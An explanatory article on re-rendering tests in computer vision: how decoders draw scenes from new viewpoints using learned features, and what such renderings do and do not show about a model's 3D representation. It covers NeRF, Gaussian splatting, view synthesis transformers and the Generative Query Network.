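# Re-rendering learned scene representations to test what a vision model has encoded

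## What is a re-rendering test, and what is it meant to show?

A re-rendering test is a way to find out how much of a scene's three-dimensional structure a computer vision model has captured. Vision models turn photographs into internal features, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. In a re-rendering test, researchers pass those features to a second network or a graphics program, which draws the scene from a camera position the model had no picture from. They then compare the drawing with a real photograph taken from that position. If the two match, the features probably contained some information about the scene's spatial layout. It is harder to tell how much, because the network or program that drew the scene may have supplied much of that information itself.

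Szymanowicz, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a typical comparison of this kind in *LagerNVS*, using RealEstate10K, a collection of about 65,000 video clips of indoor scenes. The model receives two frames from each test clip, such as a kitchen seen from the doorway and from beside the window. It computes features from them and decodes those features into a 256-by-256-pixel image from a third camera position. The clip also contains the real frame from that position, so the researchers can measure the difference pixel by pixel.

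The two input frames are the *context views*, and the real frame kept back for comparison is the *held-out view*. The *encoder* is the part of the model that turns context views into features, and those features together form the *scene representation*. The *decoder*, which other papers call a renderer or generator, takes the scene representation and a *camera pose* (the position and orientation of a camera) and outputs an image. In symbols:

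z = e(I₁, I₂), then I = h(z; g)

I₁ and I₂ are the context views, e is the encoder, z the scene representation, g the new camera pose, h the decoder, and I the rendered image. Computer vision researchers call this task *novel view synthesis*.

The encoder never receives g. It computes z once, and the decoder can then render the room from any number of positions. This separation makes the test informative because anything correct in the picture must have come through z or from the decoder's training. Most arguments about the method concern how much each contributes.

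### Scoring the picture

Researchers usually report three scores. The oldest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white),

PSNR = 10 log10(1/MSE)

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between the pixels of the two images. The unit is the decibel, higher is better, and every extra 10 decibels means a squared error ten times smaller. The best version of LagerNVS reached 31.39 decibels on RealEstate10K with two context views. That corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 2.7 per cent of the range from black to white.

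*Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) introduced SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, the distance between two images in the features of a deep network, adjusted to fit human judgments of similarity. A lower LPIPS is better. LagerNVS scored 0.928 on SSIM and 0.078 on LPIPS.

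The extra scores are included because PSNR is a poor guide to what people see. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in several ways, adjusting each change to give the same squared error, equal to a PSNR of about 25 decibels. A uniform shift in brightness left SSIM at 0.99, while blurring cut it to 0.71. Blur is the main concern in re-rendering because, when the features don't specify where an edge is, a decoder trained on squared error tends to output the average of the possibilities. This blurs the edge but lowers PSNR only a little. None of the three scores measures distance or shape, because they all compare flat images.

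### Why the camera has to move

Decoding the features from the original viewpoint and checking whether the input photograph comes back would be simpler, but it would test very little. A scene representation that was only a flat copy of the photograph, with no depth information, would pass perfectly.

If the camera moves 20 centimetres to one side, the flat copy no longer matches the view. In a 256-pixel image with a 90-degree field of view, a chair one metre away shifts by about 26 pixels and a wall four metres away by about 6. To get both shifts right, a decoder needs information about these distances. The movement also uncovers parts of the wall that the chair was hiding, which the decoder has to fill in from another context view or guess.

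An older experiment on hands gives some idea of how large the difference can be. In *Learning Pose Specific Representations by Predicting Different Views*, Poier, Schinagl and Bischof (2018) trained two networks of the same design on depth images of a hand. One, an autoencoder, learned to redraw its input, while the other learned to draw the hand as a second camera had captured it. The researchers then fixed both encoders and trained a linear map from their features to the positions of the hand's joints. The autoencoder drew cleaner pictures, but with all 43,640 labelled frames its average error was 47.1 millimetres, compared with 29.0 for the network that had learned to change viewpoint.

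So a good picture from the original viewpoint went together with worse information about the hand. The experiment compares two training methods, which is not quite the same as comparing two tests, and a linear map can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. More labels would not have closed the gap, though, because the autoencoder's error was already 48.0 millimetres with only 100 labels.

Moving the camera is not always enough either, because a blend of two context views may come close to a held-out view that lies between them. *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable* (Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann, 2025) found this kind of blending in RayZer and RUST, two models that infer camera poses from the images instead of receiving them. The inferred "poses" encoded how to mix the context views at hand, and they produced a different camera movement when used in another scene.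 The paper therefore proposes *transferability* as the requirement for real view synthesis, meaning that a pose inferred from one scene should produce the same camera movement in another.

### Where the decoder comes from

The same score can mean quite different things depending on who trained the decoder, when, and on what. Researchers use three set-ups.

In **joint training**, the encoder and decoder are trained together to render scenes. *Scene Representation Transformer* (2021), an early example, trains all its parts to reduce the squared error on new views and evaluates them on scenes that were not in the training data. LagerNVS also uses joint training, but its encoder starts from the weights of VGGT, a network already trained for 3D reconstruction. Successful renderings from these models show that training on view synthesis can produce features from which a scene can be redrawn, but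 they are not evidence about models trained on other tasks.

Joint training also doesn't determine how much of the reconstruction depends on the encoder and how much on the decoder. In *Less Decoder is More Encoder*, Kaashyap, Anthony and colleagues (2026) gave their decoder progressively more freedom to combine information across the picture. Reconstruction improved, but the encoder's features became less useful for matching points and estimating camera poses. They conclude that reconstruction quality alone is "a poor proxy for representation quality".

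The other two set-ups use *frozen features*, meaning that the model's weights don't change during the test. They resemble a *probe*, a small predictor trained to read one property, such as depth, from a model's features. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) explain why freezing matters. If researchers retrain the whole model and it then does well on a 3D task, the original features may already have held 3D structure, or the old weights may just have been a good starting point for learning it. A decoder on frozen features is in effect a large probe that outputs an image. Its advantage is that it needs only photographs, whereas a depth probe needs measured depth.

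With a **later decoder**, researchers freeze the encoder and train a decoder for it across many scenes. Szymanowicz and colleagues offer a direct comparison with joint training, on a more difficult set of scenes called DL3DV:

| Encoder | Training | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from VGGT | joint | 21.02 |
| VGGT, frozen | decoder and other new parts only | 19.01 |
| Starts from random weights | joint | 18.03 |

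Freezing the encoder raised the squared error by roughly 60 per cent. The pictures from the frozen version lacked reflections and had poor textures, so the higher error should not be read as missing geometry. VGGT learned to reconstruct shape, and colours and reflections are a nuisance for that task. Even so, the frozen encoder beat one trained for rendering from scratch.

A re-rendering test can use a decoder that has not learned to change viewpoint. *C3G* (2025) takes features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and attaches them to small semi-transparent blobs in 3D space (a technique called *Gaussian splatting*). It renders the features from a new position and passes them to an existing decoder that turns DINOv2 features into images. The resulting images have slight deformations in fine detail. But C3G estimates the blobs, so the layout does not come from DINOv2 alone.

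A **per-scene readout** is a small network that researchers fit from scratch to each scene. *Feat2GS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-layer readout that turns the frozen features at each pixel into one blob with a position, a shape, an opacity and, in some versions of the test, a colour. The researchers adjust the readout until the blobs reproduce the context views, then score it on held-out views. Because the readout is fitted to only one scene, it has no *decoder prior*, meaning knowledge of typical scenes that could fill in what the features lack. It could still memorise the scene it is fitted to, so Chen and colleagues keep it small.

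A control test replaced the features with each pixel's coordinates, colour and image number. On DTU, a set of photographed objects, this scored 16.09 decibels, against 20.76 to 21.78 for the features of ten vision models. The features clearly contributed to the result, but so did a separate reconstruction network, DUSt3R, which supplied the camera poses and a first 3D point cloud.

### Four claims that a good rendering might support

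A convincing image can lead people to draw broad conclusions about what a model has encoded. *State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (Tewari, Fried and colleagues, 2020) reports that the developers of the Generative Query Network, an early system of this type, credited it with "an implicit notion of 3D" because it could draw arbitrary views with correct occlusion. That phrase can cover at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

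The weakest claim is that the scene's contents are **recoverable** from the features. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) defines 3D awareness similarly. A model is more aware if a shallow readout, with its size and training data held constant, reconstructs the scene from the model's frozen features with less error. Fixing the size matters because a large decoder may work out structure for which the features contain only weak cues. *SeeSE3* (2026) objects to heavy decoders on these grounds, since they might show that geometric information exists in the features without showing whether the features are organised by it. El Banani and colleagues deliberately use a more flexible probe than the usual linear one, because they see no reason why a model should store 3D properties linearly. They seem to be right if the claim is only about recoverability. Supporting that claim requires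 good scores on held-out views and a control, like the one in Feat2GS, showing that the decoder does much worse without the features.

A stronger claim is that the features are consistent across viewpoints, so that a chair leg produces similar features from the doorway and from the window. El Banani and colleagues tested this by matching patches between two photographs using their features, with no trained probe. Models that did well on depth and surface orientation from a single image often failed to match patches correctly when the viewpoint changed by a large angle. A re-rendering test can miss this failure because the decoder receives the features of all context views together and may learn to reconcile them, so consistency needs a separate matching test.

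Another claim is that the implied geometry is **correct**, for example that the wall really is four metres away. The direct way to test this is to compare the geometry with measured depth or a scanned surface. Chen and colleagues argue that rendering can stand in for such measurements. On DTU, which includes scanned point clouds, PSNR had a correlation of 0.95 with the accuracy of the reconstructed points and 0.80 with their completeness. This is a fair reason to rank models by their renderings, but a much weaker reason to trust the geometry of any particular scene, because a stretch of blank wall gives nearly the same pixels at three metres as at four.

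The last claim is that the structure is **used**, meaning that the model relies on it for its own task. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) shows that recovering information from a model's features does not establish that the model uses it. Ding rendered pairs of spheres from many directions while keeping their centres at the same pixels, and found that a linear readout could recover the viewing direction to within a few degrees from each of eight frozen models. Ding then edited the part of the features that carried the direction in one of these models, the image generator PixArt-α. If the generator had been using that information to set the viewpoint, the viewpoint should have changed, but the objects changed instead. PixArt-α may still encode the viewpoint in some other form that the edit did not reach. Finding out even this much required intervening inside the model, which a re-rendering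 test alone does not do.

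## How is an image from a new viewpoint decoded from learned features?

Some decoders use fixed geometry to calculate where things appear in the new view and learn only the scene's contents. Others learn the whole calculation from examples. In a re-rendering test, a 3D fact built into the decoder isn't evidence that the features encode that fact.

Fixed geometry is easiest to follow with a *feature volume*, a 3D grid that represents a scene with a learned feature vector in each cell. *Control-NeRF* (Lazova, Guzov and colleagues, 2022) used a grid with 128 cells per side and 64 numbers per cell, or about 134 million numbers per scene.

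### Filling the grid

Most encoders work on flat images. For each context view they output a feature map, which is a coarse image with a feature vector at each position instead of a colour. Sitzmann, Thies and colleagues (2018), in *DeepVoxels*, moved such features into a grid by a step they call lifting. Their program takes the centre of each cell, calculates where that point would appear in the photograph, and copies the feature at that position into the cell. The calculation is the standard equation for a pinhole camera:

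d · (u, v, 1) = K(Rx + t)

Here x is the centre of the cell, R and t describe the camera's pose, and K holds its focal length and image centre. The result is a position (u, v) in the photograph and a depth d in front of the camera. The position usually falls between entries of the feature map, so the program blends the four nearest entries.

Lifting features from a single photograph into a 3D grid doesn't determine how far away objects are. All the cells along a camera ray project to the same position in the photograph, so they all receive the same feature. A cushion's features, for example, appear in every cell along the rays that reach it, including cells in front of the cushion and behind it.

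A second context view leaves streaks from another direction. Where the cushion really is, the two streaks cross and the features agree. In the empty air in front of it, cushion features from one view meet wall features from the other. A network that combines the views can use this agreement to work out which cells contain a surface. DeepVoxels adds one view at a time, with a small recurrent network at each cell:

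new feature = (1 − Z) × old feature + Z × proposal

The network uses the old feature and the newly lifted one to compute both the proposal and the gate Z, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the feature vector. Another network then fills holes in the grid.

Comparing views can locate the cushion even if the 2D features record only colour, as long as the camera poses are known. The geometry in a feature volume may therefore come from the poses and the lifting step, and the encoder may have contributed no information about depth. A test with a single context view rules this out, since there is no second streak to compare.

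### Drawing one pixel

To draw a new view, the decoder sends a ray from the new camera through each pixel and picks a series of points along it. Each point lies between eight cell centres, and the decoder mixes their features by *trilinear interpolation*, using weights that add up to 1. A cell's weight is the product of its closeness to the point along each of the three axes. If a point lies a quarter of the way to the next cell along one axis and halfway along the other two, the four nearer cells get a weight of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1875 each, and the four farther ones get 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625 each.

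A small network then turns the mixed feature into a colour c and an opacity α, where 0 means empty space and 1 means a solid surface. Control-NeRF uses the same network for every scene. Lazova and colleagues trained it on several scenes at once and then froze its weights, so a new scene required only a new grid. When they copied the cells containing a model T-rex into the grid of a garden scene, the unchanged network drew the T-rex in the garden. The grid clearly stores objects by location, but the design nearly guarantees this. The network receives the feature and the viewing direction but not the point's coordinates, so the location has to come from the grid.

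The last step combines the samples along the ray into one pixel:

C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Each sample's weight is its own opacity times the share of light that the samples in front of it let through. Take a ray with three samples, one, two and three metres from the camera, in shades of grey from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Distance | Opacity | Share let through by samples in front | Weight | Grey value | Contribution |
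|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 m | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.432 |
| 3 m | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.162 | 1.0 | 0.162 |

The pixel's value is 0.614. The white sample at three metres is the most opaque of the three, but it contributes little because the sample at two metres hides most of it. Occlusion follows from the formula, so the features only have to specify how opaque each place is. The weights add up to 0.982, and the remaining 0.018 goes to the background, which is black here.

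Averaging the distances with the same weights gives an estimated depth of (0.1 × 1 + 0.72 × 2 + 0.162 × 3) / 0.982, or about 2.06 metres. The decoder can therefore produce a depth map even though it was trained only on photographs. Training works because a small change in any feature causes a small, calculable change in the pixel, so the error in the picture can be used to work out how to adjust the features.

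The depth estimate is an average, so it can fall where there is no surface. For example, two half-visible surfaces at one and three metres would give a depth of two metres. Correct views can also come from wrong geometry, because surfaces at different distances can produce the same pixel, as with the blank wall mentioned earlier.

### When the decoder has to learn occlusion

DeepVoxels came before this formula was common in neural rendering and uses a learned network to handle occlusion instead. The network takes all the features along a ray and their distances, and outputs a visibility weight for each cell. The weights add up to 1, which discourages mixing several depths, but the network has to learn which cell is in front. A second, two-dimensional network turns the weighted features into the final image.

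Sitzmann and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four scanned objects, with 479 images per object, and tested it on 1,000 other views. The average PSNR was 30.55 decibels. The best alternative, an image-to-image network with no 3D grid, reached 23.63, and returning the nearest training image scored 20.94. The alternatives tended to jump between training views as the camera moved. Removing the visibility weights lowered the PSNR on a lettered cube from 28.42 to 23.26, and the cube's hidden blue side showed through the front.

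These results are strong evidence that a 3D grid is useful but weak evidence about an encoder, because DeepVoxels discards its image encoder after training and keeps only the fitted grid and the networks that render images from it. The model also drew letters much smaller than one grid cell. Sitzmann and colleagues suggest that interpolation between cells made this possible, but the two-dimensional network was trained only on that cube, so it may have stored some of the lettering in its weights.

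*Scene Representation Networks* (Sitzmann, Zollhöfer and Wetzstein, 2019) replaces the grid with a network that takes any 3D coordinate and returns the feature vector for that point, so no fixed cell size limits the detail. To draw a pixel, the decoder starts close to the camera and uses the feature at each point to predict how far to move along the ray. After a fixed number of steps, it treats the point it has reached as the surface. A final network turns the feature there into a colour without using neighbouring pixels.

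The same point in space therefore has the same colour from every direction. If the search finds the right surface, the views must be consistent. DeepVoxels can't guarantee this because its two-dimensional network uses neighbouring features, and a feature's neighbours in the image change when the camera moves.

The comparison with a simplified Generative Query Network, whose decoder contains no 3D geometry, gives some idea of how much the fixed parts help. Both models trained on 1,000 objects made of small blocks, with 15 images of each:

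| Images available for the object | Scene Representation Networks (dB) | Simplified Generative Query Network (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (training objects) | 30.41 | 20.85 |
| 2 (new objects) | 24.36 | 18.56 |
| 1 (new objects) | 18.11 | 17.51 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because for a new object Scene Representation Networks adjust a code until it reproduces the available images, whereas the Generative Query Network has to compute its representation in one pass. Still, it makes sense that fixed geometry helps greatly when several images constrain the shape and training data are scarce. It helps much less with one image, because both models then output something like the average of all objects that fit the image.

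The search along the ray sometimes gets stuck in the holes of chair backs, and the model then draws a continuous surface over them. For objects unlike those in training, the model may reproduce the texture but not the shape. The decoder also produces a depth map, so researchers can see these errors directly.

### Fitting each scene separately

The compositing formula became widely known through NeRF, short for neural radiance field. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, trained a network to take a position and a viewing direction and return a colour and a density σ. The decoder converts density into opacity by

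α = 1 − exp(−σδ)

where δ is the distance to the next sample. Density is more convenient than opacity because it doesn't depend on how closely the samples lie. A density of about 16 per metre gives an opacity of 0.8 over ten centimetres. If the decoder halves the spacing, each five-centimetre step has an opacity of about 0.55, and the two steps together still block 80 per cent of the light.

In NeRF, density depends only on position, so the solid parts of the scene are the same from every viewpoint. Colour also depends on direction, so a reflection can slide across a polished table as the camera moves. To save computation, NeRF first samples each ray evenly with a coarse network and computes the weights. It then takes more samples where the weights are large, since visible surfaces are probably there.

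NeRF fits a new network to each scene, using photographs with known camera poses. The network's weights are the scene representation, and no encoder computes them from a few images. A good NeRF rendering is therefore evidence that the photographs contained enough information to reconstruct the scene, but it isn't evidence about any vision model. NeRF is useful for re-rendering tests because its final stage can render a scene from other features, as in Control-NeRF.

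Gaussian splatting stores the scene as an explicit list of objects. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, used between one and five million soft-edged blobs per scene. Each blob has a centre, an opacity, a colour that can vary with direction, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the blob stretches along each axis. The decoder first projects every blob into the new image:

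Σ′ = J W Σ Wᵀ Jᵀ

W is the transformation from the scene's coordinates to the camera's, and J is a linear approximation of perspective near the blob. The result describes an ellipse in the image. The decoder then sorts the blobs by depth and combines them with the same formula as before, where αᵢ is now the blob's opacity multiplied by the height of its bell-shaped profile at that pixel, so a blob fades towards its edge. With the grey values from the worked example, three blobs with αᵢ values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 at a pixel would again give 0.614.

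Kerbl and colleagues also fit each scene separately. They start from a sparse set of 3D points, a by-product of estimating the camera poses, and then move, reshape, add and remove blobs until the renderings match the photographs. The resulting list of blobs is easier to inspect than a NeRF because each blob's position is stored directly as three numbers. The list is also a convenient output for a small readout network, as in Feat2GS. However, the splatting program, rather than the features under test, produces the perspective and occlusion in Feat2GS's pictures.

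### Attaching features to points

*SceneAE* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) combines explicit positions with a learned decoder. It represents a scene by 3,000 points, each with three coordinates and 64 learned numbers. That is about 200,000 numbers, compared with Control-NeRF's 134 million.

The points come from Depth Anything 3, a frozen network that estimates depth from photographs. Its estimates turn each pixel of the context views into a 3D point, and the encoder keeps 3,000 points spread widely over the scene. The encoder then projects each point back into the context views and collects Depth Anything 3's features at those positions. Further attention layers refine these features but leave the coordinates unchanged.

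To draw a new view, SceneAE projects the points onto a coarse grid laid over the image. Each grid position takes a mix of the nearest points, weighted towards those closer to the camera. This is a soft version of the z-buffer, the standard graphics method of keeping only the nearest surface at each pixel. A deep network then refines the coarse map and enlarges it 14 times in each direction to produce a colour image and a depth image.

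With nine context views, SceneAE scored 18.3 decibels on new views from DL3DV and 21.3 on RealEstate10K. LVSM, a model with no explicit 3D structure, scored 17.8 and 21.0 in the same comparison. Sun and colleagues attribute SceneAE's higher scores to its fixed 3D positions, because the decoder then doesn't have to infer which features belong to which part of the image. The small margin modestly supports this explanation, but the models also differ in other ways.

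SceneAE is harder to interpret as a re-rendering test. If a chair moves correctly when the camera moves, that is probably mainly because Depth Anything 3 estimated its distance well. The 64 learned numbers at each point mostly need to describe what is there. Sun and colleagues also report some loss of fine texture and thin structures. Both the sparse points and the learned decoder could cause this.

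Sun and colleagues also tried other encoders, in a task where a generative model had to complete a scene from one photograph. On DL3DV, Depth Anything 3 reached 15.4 decibels, VGGT 15.1, DINOv2 14.5 and an image autoencoder 14.4. DINOv2 and the autoencoder don't output depth, so they each needed an extra trained depth predictor. The scores partly measure those predictors and the generative model's guesses about unseen areas, so they aren't a reliable ranking of how much 3D structure the encoders hold.

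### Learning the whole operation

View synthesis transformers predict new views without an explicit 3D model of the scene. A transformer processes a set of feature vectors, called tokens, using *attention*, which updates each token with a weighted mix of other tokens. Each weight comes from a learned comparison between the query of the token being updated and the key of another token, and it determines how much of that other token's value enters the mix.

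In *Scene Representation Transformer* (SRT), the encoder divides the context views into patches and turns them into tokens. Attention across all the patches then produces the scene representation, a set of tokens that grows with the number of images. To render each new pixel, the decoder uses the starting point and direction of the camera ray as a query, attends to the scene tokens, and outputs a colour. The model never explicitly projects a point into an image or checks which surface is in front.

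The encoder contributes substantially to the quality of SRT's rendered images. On a set of cluttered synthetic scenes, removing the encoder's transformer lowered PSNR from 23.41 to 21.64 decibels. Compressing the scene into a single vector, with a correspondingly simpler decoder, lowered it to 20.88. The attention weights suggest that SRT learns to match objects across views. A patch showing a small chair attended mostly to patches of the same chair in the other images, even when the chair faced another way.

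SRT's developers also froze its encoder and trained a new decoder to label street scenes with 46 categories from new viewpoints. The labelled pictures looked reasonable, so the scene tokens evidently contained information about objects as well as colours. However, SRT's images of complex scenes are blurry, which the developers attribute to the difficulty of learning exactly where each ray lands. A fixed projection would calculate that position.

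*LVSM* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) took the idea further with two designs. Both receive the camera poses of the context views and describe each pixel's ray with six numbers, called Plücker coordinates. The encoder-decoder version compresses the context views into a fixed number of scene tokens. A second transformer then processes these together with tokens for the new camera's rays, and turns the ray tokens into image patches. *LagerNVS* (Szymanowicz and colleagues) uses a similar decoder, a standard 12-block transformer that discards the scene tokens at the end and converts the camera tokens into pixels.

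LVSM's decoder-only version skips the compression and processes the context tokens and ray tokens together in every layer of a single transformer. It scored 29.67 decibels on RealEstate10K with two context views, compared with 28.58 for the encoder-decoder version. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to information lost in compression.

### Why a decoder-only transformer has nothing separate to inspect

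In an encoder-decoder model, the scene representation z doesn't depend on the new camera pose g. The decoder-only LVSM instead computes the image in one operation, I = M(I₁, I₂, g). At every layer, the context tokens take in information from the ray tokens, which encode g, so the same two photographs produce different internal features for each requested view. Researchers can still examine these features, but the features combine information about the scene and the requested view, so there is no single z to freeze and decode from other viewpoints.

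LVSM also often works with a single context view, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that it understands depth and isn't merely interpolating pixels. With only one photograph, the model can't be blending context views. But the depth could still come from what it has learned about typical rooms, and the decoder-only version has no intermediate representation that could be used to separate the two explanations.

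The problem arises because the context tokens can draw on the ray tokens, and a small change can remove it. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues let all tokens draw on the context tokens but none on the ray tokens. This made the context features independent of the new camera and lowered PSNR by only about 0.7 decibels. Some of that loss probably occurred because the change also stopped the patches of the new image from exchanging information.

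*TTB* (2026) builds on a decoder-only design that uses this one-way flow. The network first processes the context views and stores their keys and values at each layer. Tokens for any new view then query this store. The store is the kind of scene representation a re-rendering test needs, but it is spread across the network's layers and is harder to separate from the decoder than a single set of tokens.

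### Does a separate representation cost quality?

*Scaling View Synthesis Transformers* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) disputes LVSM's apparent finding that the best images require giving up a separate scene representation, arguing that the comparison was unfair. Its encoder-decoder model, SVSM, keeps all the tokens from the context views instead of compressing them to a fixed number. The decoder reads these tokens without changing them, so one encoding can be used to render any number of new views.

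This greatly reduces computation in training, where models usually render several new views of each scene. The decoder-only LVSM processes the context views again for every new view. With two context views and six new ones, its main computation is proportional to 6 × (2 + 1) = 18, compared with 2 + 6 = 8 for SVSM.

At the same size and number of training steps, SVSM does worse than LVSM, the decoder-only model. Kim and colleagues expect this, because SVSM's encoder has to keep information that any future view might require, while LVSM can drop whatever is irrelevant to the view it is rendering. But SVSM can use the computation it saves for a larger network and more training. Across a wide range of training budgets, it matched LVSM's quality with about a third of the training computation. On RealEstate10K, the best SVSM scored 30.01 decibels, against 29.67 for LVSM, and it used less than half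 the computation despite having more than twice as many parameters.

This result has two limits. Fixed-size representations improved much more slowly as computation grew, both in SVSM and in the encoder-decoder version of LVSM. And with four context views, SVSM stopped improving early. Kim and colleagues fixed this by adding PRoPE, which uses the camera poses inside every attention layer to bring tokens into a common coordinate frame. With PRoPE in both models, SVSM scored 26.87 decibels on DL3DV and the decoder-only LVSM scored 26.19. So researchers can keep a separate representation without sacrificing picture quality, but SVSM needed this added geometry when it had more than two context views.

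### What each decoder supplies

Decoder designs differ in how much of the 3D calculation they fix in advance. The three facts that matter most in a re-rendering test are that perspective determines which pixel each point maps to, that near objects hide far ones, and that all views show the same surfaces.

| Decoder | Perspective | Occlusion | Same surfaces in all views |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF, Control-NeRF | fixed | fixed | fixed |
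| Gaussian splatting | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Scene Representation Networks | fixed | learned search along the ray | fixed, if the search succeeds |
| DeepVoxels | fixed | learned visibility weights | shared grid, but a learned network draws each image |
| SceneAE | fixed for the coarse map | preference for near points, then learned | shared points, but a learned network draws each image |
| SVSM with PRoPE | partly fixed | learned | shared tokens, no explicit surfaces |
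| SRT, encoder-decoder LVSM | learned | learned | shared tokens, no explicit surfaces |
| Decoder-only LVSM | learned | learned | learned |

Anything marked as fixed in the last column would be right even if the features were poor. Suppose a NeRF-type decoder draws a chair at one metre and a wall at four, and both shift by the right amount when the camera moves. This is evidence that the features encode those distances, or at least help the lifting step to infer them. But the decoder would make near things shift more in any scene, so that part of the result doesn't show what the features encode. A fixed property also doesn't guarantee correct geometry. NeRF gives all cameras the same density, but that density can be a thin fog where the real scene has a wall.

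Correct parallax is more impressive from SRT or LVSM, since nothing in their design calculates it and the model must have learned it. But the decoder has learned weights too, so the result is evidence about the whole model, not the encoder alone. SRT keeps its decoder small, with about 4 million of the model's 74 million parameters. LVSM did better with a larger decoder. When Jin and colleagues divided 24 layers between encoder and decoder, using 6 for the encoder and 18 for the decoder gave 28.32 decibels on RealEstate10K, compared with 26.80 for the reverse split. They call the decoder's parameters part of the scene representation, because the decoder keeps updating the scene tokens while it renders the image.

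## What did the Generative Query Network's renderings show about its representation?

The Generative Query Network (GQN), built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is an early case in which researchers drew broad conclusions about a representation from its renderings. In *Neural scene representation and rendering*, Eslami, Rezende and colleagues (2018) concluded from the network's pictures of computer-generated rooms that it had captured the rooms' objects, colours, layout and lighting. Most of that conclusion holds for those rooms. But the paper's supplement shows that encoders could organise the information in very different ways and still support good pictures.

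### Adding up the views

The encoder processes each context view separately. It receives a 64-by-64-pixel image x and a camera pose v, made up of three position coordinates and two angles. A convolutional network ψ turns the pair into an array of numbers, and the GQN adds the arrays from all M views entry by entry:

r = ψ(x₁, v₁) + ψ(x₂, v₂) + … + ψ(x_M, v_M)

The sum r is the scene representation, and it has the same size for one view as for twenty, regardless of their order. Training pushes ψ to produce arrays that remain meaningful when added. Eslami and colleagues suggest that ψ might, for example, turn each image into a rough overhead map of the room, so that adding maps would strengthen the evidence for each object. Performance stopped improving beyond about 30 views, possibly because the arrays began to interfere with each other.

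The supplement describes three versions of the encoder ψ. The "tower" encoder outputs a 16-by-16 grid with 256 numbers at each position, or 65,536 numbers. The "pool" encoder averages that grid into a single vector of 256 numbers, and the "pyramid" encoder uses different layers to produce a vector of the same size. A 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, so the pool vector is 1/48 the size of an image and the tower grid is more than five times as large as one. The main paper stresses that the representation can be as small as 256 numbers, but the tower was the default encoder because it learned fastest.

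### Drawing with random numbers

The GQN's decoder, or generator, builds up an image in 12 steps. At each step it uses r, the new camera pose g and its work so far to calculate Gaussian distributions. It then draws random numbers z from them, which influence the rest of the picture. The same r can therefore lead to several different pictures, which avoids the usual blur when the context views don't show what is behind an object.

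During training, a helper network that sees the held-out view x proposes values for z. The GQN then minimises

loss = −log p(x | z, g, r) + KL(q ‖ π)

The first term penalises pictures that differ from the held-out view. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the helper's probability distribution q is from the generator's own distribution π, which depends only on r and g. At test time the generator draws z from π without the helper, so z carries no extra information about the real view. Any detail specific to a test scene has to come through r or be a lucky guess.

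### What the generator needs to be told

The main experiments used two million square rooms with five images of each, and a tenth of the rooms were used only for testing. Each room contained one to three objects of seven possible shapes, with random positions, sizes and colours. The wall and floor textures and the light's position also varied. The GQN drew other views of a test room from a single image, and these were mostly indistinguishable from the real ones. Its loss was about the same on training and test rooms, so it had not simply memorised the training rooms.

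Eslami and colleagues reason that "the generator can succeed only if r contains accurate and complete information" about the scene. In this information they include the identities, positions, colours and counts of the objects, the colours of the room and the position of the light. The encoder never receives g, so r has to work for any requested view. A generator that wasn't trained on this room can't reliably render its sphere as green unless r encodes that colour.

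The same paper notes that the generator learns what all scenes have in common and fills in the details. For a robot arm, r only needs to specify the joint angles, because the generator has learned the arm's shape. In a DeepMind summary of the work, Eslami and Rezende (2018) give the example of a blue cube, which r can describe with a few numbers while the generator produces the pixels.

This remark narrows the first argument considerably, because the representation needs to hold only what varies between scenes and what the generator can't predict. Roughly 25 numbers would describe one of these rooms completely, with seven for each of three objects (shape, two position coordinates, rotation, size and two colour values), two for the light, and one each for the wall and floor textures. The argument still holds for those properties, at least to the accuracy visible in a 64-pixel image. It doesn't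 hold for the form of a cone, the size of the room or the rules of perspective and shadow, because these were the same in every room and the generator could store them in its weights.

One of the other data sets gives better evidence about shape. Each scene contained a single object made of seven coloured cubes, joined along a random path through a 3D grid. The GQN drew unfamiliar test objects accurately from all sides, often after seeing only one image. The generator may have learned what a cube looks like, but it had to get the arrangement of the seven cubes from r, because the arrangement differed from object to object.

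Some tests with unfamiliar objects show the generator's contribution more directly. With one context view, the GQN drew an ordinary cylinder correctly from every side. A half-cylinder was not in its training data, and its pictures of that shape from a single view became inconsistent far from the original camera position, but were accurate with five views. So the hidden side of the ordinary cylinder probably came largely from what the generator had learned about cylinders.

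Variation in the training scenes also matters for the claim about counts. In *Learning Spatial Common Sense with Geometry-Aware Recurrent Networks*, Tung, Cheng and Fragkiadaki (2019) trained a version of the tower model without random numbers on 300 tabletop scenes of exactly two objects each. Tested on scenes with four objects, it failed to draw more than two. They suggest that such models may memorise views and interpolate a little between them. Their own model, which lifts image features into a feature volume, handled the four objects much better.

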